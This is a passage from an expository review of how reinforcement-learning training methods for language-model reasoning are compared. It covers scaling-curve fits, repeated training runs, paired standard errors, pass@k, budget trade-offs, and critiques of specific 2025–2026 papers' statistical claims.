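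In the third test, the models had to apply a changed rule of mathematics, such as a different order of operations. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% because the models often kept using the familiar rule. Chen and colleagues report this only for models trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether that training caused the problem or the models were just as prone to it before.

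### Comparing algorithms under equal conditions

Re-testing released models isn't a fair way to compare training algorithms, because the models also differ in training data, compute and starting point, which controlled experiments keep the same.

The largest is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and held back 1,000 of them for testing, with 16 answers to each. Instead of comparing scores at one moment, they fitted a curve to each run:

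score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods start at 30%, both with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and takes 2,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The second has a ceiling of 61% and takes 5,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours the first leads 41.0% to 38.9%, so a comparison that stopped there would favor it, but after 16,000 the second leads 53.6% to 49.6%.

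To measure how much these curves vary by chance, Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe three times and estimated a margin of error of 2 points for the ceiling. Even with a test of 1,000 problems, that margin is as large as many of the gains reported in RLVR papers. Some changes raised the ceiling by clearly more than 2 points. Calculating the model's final layer in FP32, a more precise number format, raised it from 52% to 61%, because the generation and training software otherwise compute slightly different token probabilities. Two algorithms, GSPO and CISPO, also reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. They differ from DAPO mainly in how they correct for changes to the model since it generated the answers.

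Most other choices, including how to normalize advantages, mainly affected the speed of learning. Even the large effects depended on the rest of the recipe, so an algorithm that wins in one setup may have no advantage in another. When Khatri and colleagues put DAPO's rule back into their finished recipe, the model learned more slowly but reached about the same performance ceiling. Removing the FP32 calculation from that recipe also made little difference, although it still mattered for a larger model.

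Their curves leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including early results made the fits unstable. The runs in *DyJR* took about 640 GPU-hours, and those in *GRAFT* took as few as 17. GPU-hours on different chips and models aren't directly comparable, but many academic comparisons probably end while the ranking of methods could still change.

Several smaller studies found that simple methods do as well as complicated ones. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested common techniques one at a time. Combining two of them with the basic PPO training rule was enough to beat more elaborate algorithms in its experiments. One scales each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in the whole batch, and the other gives every token equal weight regardless of answer length.

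*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that models learn best from their mistakes. Replacing the group's mean reward in GRPO with 0 makes the model learn only from correct answers, and replacing it with 1 makes it learn only from wrong ones. In theory, all three versions push the model in the same direction on average, and in the experiments they reached similar pass@1. The earlier claim rested mainly on pass@k, so both results may be right.

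The choice of measure also matters in Cao and colleagues' comparison of Cue-GRPO and GRPO. Over three training seeds, Cue-GRPO's pass@1 on AIME was 0.1 points lower, 1.0 higher and 0.5 lower than GRPO's, so neither method was consistently better. Its pass@256 was higher with all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. Cue-GRPO seems to help the model find rare solutions without making a typical answer more accurate.

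An older method can look better in copied scores than in a new test. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its own method with GRPO and two earlier variants, DRA-GRPO and GRPO-CARE. In its pass@1 table, which uses a published score for DRA-GRPO, DRA-GRPO is about 4.5 points above GRPO on average. When the researchers tested the released DRA-GRPO model by pass@4, it was 2.5 points below GRPO. The change of measure may explain part of this reversal, since GRPO-CARE also went from 0.5 points above GRPO at pass@1 to 1.1 below at pass@4, but DRA-GRPO's advantage is not established.

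Some new methods have convincing support. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) compared its method, CompPO, with GRPO, training each with five seeds on the same budget. Final accuracy averaged 61.4% for CompPO and 53.8% for GRPO, and the worst CompPO run beat the best GRPO run. If the methods were equally good, one method's five runs would all beat the other's in only 2 of 252 cases, or 0.8%. CompPO also led at all three learning rates tested, so a badly chosen learning rate for GRPO probably doesn't explain the gap.

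CompPO's lead over GRPO would have been 5.5 points instead of 7.6 if each run had been judged by its best checkpoint. GRPO lost 2.4 points between its peak and the end of training, while CompPO lost only 0.3, so part of CompPO's advantage is greater stability. GRPO also had only four answers to each of four problems per update, so many groups of answers probably lacked the mix of right and wrong that it needs. Only one GRPO run used eight answers to each of eight problems.

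## What a paper should report

CompPO's lead over GRPO is convincing mainly because it held across five training runs per method. But none of the published recommendations compared here clearly calls for repeated training. They mostly cover how to evaluate a finished language model, and they differ on how to do that.

### Four sets of recommendations

Hochlehnert et al. and Tu et al. wrote their recommendations for research on reasoning models, while Miller and Wang wrote theirs for language-model tests in general.

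| | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Miller | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | At least ten runs on small tests | At least three seeds | Enough answers to make sampling noise small beside problem-selection noise | Several answers per problem |
| Decoding settings | Tuned for each model, then fixed across tests | The same for both models | No lowering of temperature to reduce noise | No recommendation |
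| Uncertainty | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation or confidence interval | Standard error over problems, clustered if problems are related | Separate figures for each source of noise |
| Comparison | Significance of the difference | Accuracy against number of attempts, at equal budgets | Paired differences, planned with a power analysis | Paired differences |
| Contamination | Not in the list | A screen, plus one clean test | Not covered | Not covered |
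| Release | Container, code, prompts and outputs | Dataset versions, prompts and filtering rules | Paired errors and correlations | Results for each problem |

The difference between three repeats and ten is smaller than it looks, because answer-sampling noise depends on the total number of answers. Ten runs with one answer per problem give ten answers to each problem, while three seeds with 32 answers each give 96. With only three seeds, a paper should calculate the error from the individual answers instead of the spread between runs. Tu and colleagues don't say whether they mean seeds for training or for testing. A paper could follow either group's advice with only one trained model per method.

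Hochlehnert and colleagues want each model tested with its own best decoding settings, while Tu and colleagues want the same settings for both models, so that neither benefits from a different way of searching. A paper can report both results, with the best settings tuned on other problems. Comparing the two would help show whether a lead comes only from sharpening.

Miller also warns that lowering the temperature can increase the variance from problem selection. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. Repeated runs then agree perfectly, but the problem-selection variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more answers to the same questions can't reduce it.

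The most important difference concerns uncertainty. The standard deviation between runs leaves out the choice of problems, so Wang considers it the wrong error bar for nearly all tests. Miller suggests printing the number of questions and the standard error beside every score, and adding a table of paired differences with their standard errors, intervals and correlations. The correlation between two models' results on individual problems is especially useful, because it lets readers calculate the paired error themselves:

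standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 6.5 points and their correlation is 0.89, the paired standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points. If the paper doesn't report the correlation, a reader would have to assume the scores are uncorrelated, which gives 9.2 points.

Tu and colleagues also want papers to report how often a model declines to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. In their test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered and the R1-Distill model of the same size left 76. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost identical (17.4% and 17.5%). These measures help in judging whether a model is reliable in use, but they matter less for AIME scores because a blind guess at an AIME answer almost never succeeds.

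### Matching the evidence to the claim

The same table of scores can support claims of very different breadth, so no single checklist suits every paper. The recommendations below combine the four lists with the error estimates from the earlier sections.

| Claim | Repeats | Problems | Model families | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This checkpoint beats that one on this test" | One training run each; 32 to 64 answers per problem | The test itself | One | Difference against answer-sampling error |
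| "It is better at contest mathematics" | One training run each; about 16 answers per problem | About 105 clean problems to detect 5 points, 290 to detect 3 | One | Paired test over problems |
| "This algorithm is better" | At least four training runs per method, with equal tuning | As for contest mathematics | At least two, one of them not Qwen | Paired test over problems, and a comparison of run averages |

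The narrowest claim, which covers only the problems tested, is easy to support. With 64 answers to each of thirty problems and the answer-sampling noise of the worked example, a comparison can detect a difference of about 2.7 points on those problems. Such a result is useful for checking that a training run worked, but it is weak evidence about other problems.

The problem counts for the second claim are based on the same assumption as before, that the difference between the two models' chances of solving a problem has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across problems. They are also based on the assumption that the problems are new to the model, as in a contest held after the base model's release.

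The third claim needs at least four training runs per method. With three runs each, an exact test that shuffles the labels can't give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With four runs each, the smallest possible value is 2/70, or 0.029. A t-test can reach significance with three runs, but it assumes a distribution shape that three runs are too few to check.

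Wang is wary of judging significance by the variation between training seeds. In comparisons of models trained with different seeds, one question-answering test produced significant differences more often than chance would, and another produced them less often. Two runs of one recipe can produce models that really differ, so the first result isn't an error in the test.

A paper making the broadest claim should also use a rule fixed in advance for choosing checkpoints and give the baseline as many tuning runs as the new method. It could then report that, over four training runs each, the new method scored 2.1 points higher than GRPO on 130 new problems, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.8.

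### Spending a fixed budget

Researchers with limited computing power have to choose between more answers per problem, more problems and more training runs. In Miller's example, where the number of problems is fixed at 198, going from one answer per problem to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. (With the variance corrected as before, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8.) When no more problems are available, extra answers are therefore well worth generating at first.

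To include training runs, the formula for comparing two methods becomes:

(standard error of the difference)² = 2S/R + [D + (2P + 2A/k) / R] / N

R is the number of training runs per method, N the number of problems and k the number of answers per problem. S is the shared run variance, P the problem-specific run variance and A the answer-sampling variance. D measures how much the methods' lasting advantage varies by problem.

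Suppose the shared variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, the problem-specific variation 8 points, and the lasting differences 10 points. With these values, runs of one method have a standard deviation of 1.8 points on a single AIME exam, as GRPO had in *DyJR*. The values also reproduce the 15 points assumed above for two individual models. Suppose also that each training run takes 17 GPU-hours, about as many as GRPO on SmolLM3, and that one GPU-hour produces 2,000 answers.

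| Training runs per method | Problems | Answers per problem | Total GPU-hours | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 34 | 23.0 points |
| 1 | 30 | 32 | 35 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 64 | 36 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 130 | 8 | 35 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 130 | 32 | 38 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 105 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 130 | 8 | 105 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 130 | 32 | 114 | 3.9 |

Spreading roughly the same number of answers over 130 problems instead of 30 lowers the minimum from 9.5 points to 6.5 without extra compute. That is a larger reduction than from adding two training runs per method and testing on 30 problems, which triples the compute. But with one run per method, the minimum can't fall below 4.0 points however long the test is, so beyond a few hundred problems, only more training runs help. The entries for three runs are somewhat optimistic because they were calculated as if the variation between runs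 were known.

If clean problems were free and unlimited, one answer to each would always be the best use of a fixed number of answers. In reality, somebody has to find each problem, check its answer and make sure it is new. The best number of answers per problem then depends on the relative costs:

k = √[(A × cost of a problem) / (V × cost of an answer)]

V is the variance across problems of the difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly. In the worked example, A is 0.087 and V is 0.0225. If preparing a problem costs as much as generating 100 answers, the best k is about 20.

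Whether researchers should first extend the test or repeat the training depends on how much compute training takes. When runs need as much compute as those in *DyJR*, a longer test with many answers per problem adds almost nothing by comparison, so researchers should extend the test as far as they can before training again. But some methods can train a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about one GPU-hour. Comparing two such methods with five runs each takes about ten GPU-hours, so there is little excuse for running each only once.

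The 130 problems in the example match the four final-answer contests that MathArena used in 2025. Pooling them gives roughly half the problem-selection error of a single AIME exam. Adding old contests to reach the same number would bring contamination back. Suppose 30 problems are new and 100 are old, and one method gains 4 points on the old ones by making the model recall answers more reliably. This adds 3.1 points to the method's pooled score, and the larger test puts a narrower interval around that inflated score. A paper that reports scores on old contests should keep them separate from scores on new ones.

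### How papers reported their results in 2026

Some papers from 2026 already follow parts of this advice. *STEPS* reports intervals over problems, *KACE* declines to claim a significant effect, and *CircuitLens* compares training runs.

Lin and colleagues came closer to claiming too much. They tested the GRPO and TGRL models five times each, with 16 answers per problem, and called the results "statistical evidence" that the improvements in their main table are reproducible. The last column below divides each lead by its standard error, calculated from the reported deviations.

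| Model and test | GRPO | TGRL | Lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 57.3 ± 3.8 | 64.2 ± 4.1 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 43.2 ± 1.8 | 48.7 ± 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 14B, AMC 2023 | 92.4 ± 1.2 | 91.9 ± 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 59.5 ± 2.5 | 65.3 ± 3.5 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 45.3 ± 2.6 | 48.3 ± 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 32B, AMC 2023 | 87.9 ± 1.4 | 91.8 ± 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

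With the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, TGRL's lead is 3.0 points and its standard deviation is 3.3, so the TGRL paper is wrong to say that the gaps on AIME consistently exceed the individual standard deviations. If we compare the leads with standard errors instead, most are good evidence that these TGRL checkpoints beat these GRPO checkpoints on these problems. When the standard error also accounts for the choice of problems, the largest lead, 6.9 points, falls to about 1.9 standard errors.

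With 16 independent answers to each of thirty problems, the standard deviation between tests can be at most 2.3 points, but seven of the eight deviations on AIME are larger. Either the answers weren't independent or something else changed between the tests, and the paper doesn't explain which.

None of this measures how TGRL would do if trained again. The best hints come from experiments that Lin and colleagues ran for other reasons. When they trained the 14-billion-parameter model with eight answers per problem instead of four, TGRL's lead over GRPO on the six-benchmark average fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. They describe this as consistent with a 1.4-point advantage in the main table, but that was the lead over DAPO, not GRPO. They also varied how many of the four training answers were sampled at the low temperature, and the average was 69.4% with one, 67.1% with two and 68.1% with three.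 If the dip at two is due to chance, a single run can be off by about as much as TGRL's lead over DAPO.

Jang and colleagues did repeat their training, but their abstract still gives the slightly larger gains from the main table. They also compared methods using equal compute, which few papers do. GRAFT produced two trained models in 40.9 GPU-hours, with an average score 2.5 points above GRPO's for similar compute. The error bars in that comparison again cover only repeated tests of the same checkpoints.

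Jang and colleagues tested GRAFT's components by removing or changing one at a time and comparing each result with the full version. In six of the eight tests, SmolLM3's average score fell by 1.9 to 2.5 points. GRPO runs on this model had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 2.1. The full-version run used for comparison also scored above the full version's three-run average, and measured against that average, the six losses shrink to between 0.9 and 1.5 points. All eight changes lowered the score, but they were compared with the same unusually good run, so they aren't eight independent pieces of evidence.

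### A standard for a whole literature

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews on-policy self-distillation and tries to apply a standard to that entire line of research. In this method, a model learns from a copy of itself that can see extra information, such as the reference solution. The copy scores every token of the model's own attempt, so the model gets much more feedback than a single right-or-wrong reward.

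Before discussing results, they set out what they would look for: scores averaged over several samples and seeds with a confidence interval, and pass@k alongside the average. They also list four controls:

- giving the copy empty or random extra information
- comparing methods at equal compute
- comparing older benchmarks with newer ones
- repeating the experiment outside the Qwen family

These controls are well chosen. The random-information control would reveal an effect like the one random rewards had on Qwen. Equal compute matters because self-distillation generates far fewer tokens than GRPO, yet its training steps took longer on an 8-billion-parameter model (20.6 seconds each, compared with 11.2 for GRPO).

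The standard helps where Robert and Qader apply it. They point out that a reported rise on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9% used the best checkpoint, and that the score at the end of training was 41.1%, which reduces the gain from 7.2 points to 4.4. They also cite a case in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. Reporting only the average score would have hidden that loss.

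The review says it applies these criteria throughout, but it presents many results without the details needed to judge them. It reports that one method beat standard self-distillation by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11, with 12 answers per problem, but doesn't give the number of training runs or an uncertainty interval. Another method gained between 0.95 and 2.33 points on three Qwen3 models. With the noise level from the worked example, such a difference would have a standard error of 2.0 points on 90 contest problems with 12 answers each, before counting variation between training runs.

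The original papers may not have reported these details, in which case a reviewer can't supply them. But Robert and Qader could have added columns for training runs, intervals and model families to their summary table, and blank cells would have shown which details were missing. They warn in their conclusion that most of the work consists of recent preprints on one model family, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that three results are established.

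### Cost and small gains

The main objection to stricter standards is that small laboratories can't afford them. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite work suggesting that reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning is computationally infeasible. Tu and colleagues accept that their own standard makes evaluation more expensive and call this a necessary trade-off when results are used to justify deployment. That reply doesn't help a group with enough computing power for only two training runs.

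Much of the advice takes almost no extra work, however. Paired tests and intervals need only the results for each problem, which evaluation software already produces. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that turns these results into intervals, significance tests and corrected comparisons of many models, without a GPU. In a reanalysis of one public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. Publishing the results for each problem takes even less work and lets others do the analysis. Wang would have the people who run benchmarks measure the noise once, so that most researchers could look it up.

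Averaging results over saved checkpoints can also make a comparison more precise without further training. Wang compared two training runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This method also avoids picking a lucky checkpoint, but it can't show how a new training run would turn out.

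Repeated training is the main expense, but a group can reduce it by doing the repeats on a small model and training a larger one only once, as a check. It can also move some of its budget from testing components to repeating the main comparison, since one run is often not enough to detect a component's effect. A group that can afford only one run per method can still publish the result, as long as it claims only that one trained model beat another.

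Strict standards could discard useful small gains. Five improvements of 1 point each could add up to 5 points, and a test that detects only differences of at least 6 points would probably miss them all. This is a good reason not to require significance for publication, but it doesn't justify calling a 1-point lead an improvement when the interval runs from −4 to +6. A paper can report the estimate and the interval and leave open whether the method improves performance.

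Combining studies can also reveal small gains. If ten groups each measured the same method with a standard error of 2 points, and their errors were independent, the average of their results would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The groups would need different problems as well as different training runs, because ten studies on AIME 2025 would share the same problem-selection error. They would also have to publish unfavorable results.

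The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two methods that are equally simple and require similar compute can reasonably take the one with the higher score, even if the difference is far from statistically significant. Adding a complicated component to a training system requires better evidence, because it adds work to every later experiment.

Loose standards can also cause researchers to reject small improvements. If a lucky run gives a method a score 3 points too high, later papers have to beat that score. A new method that is truly 2 points better would then appear 1 point worse.
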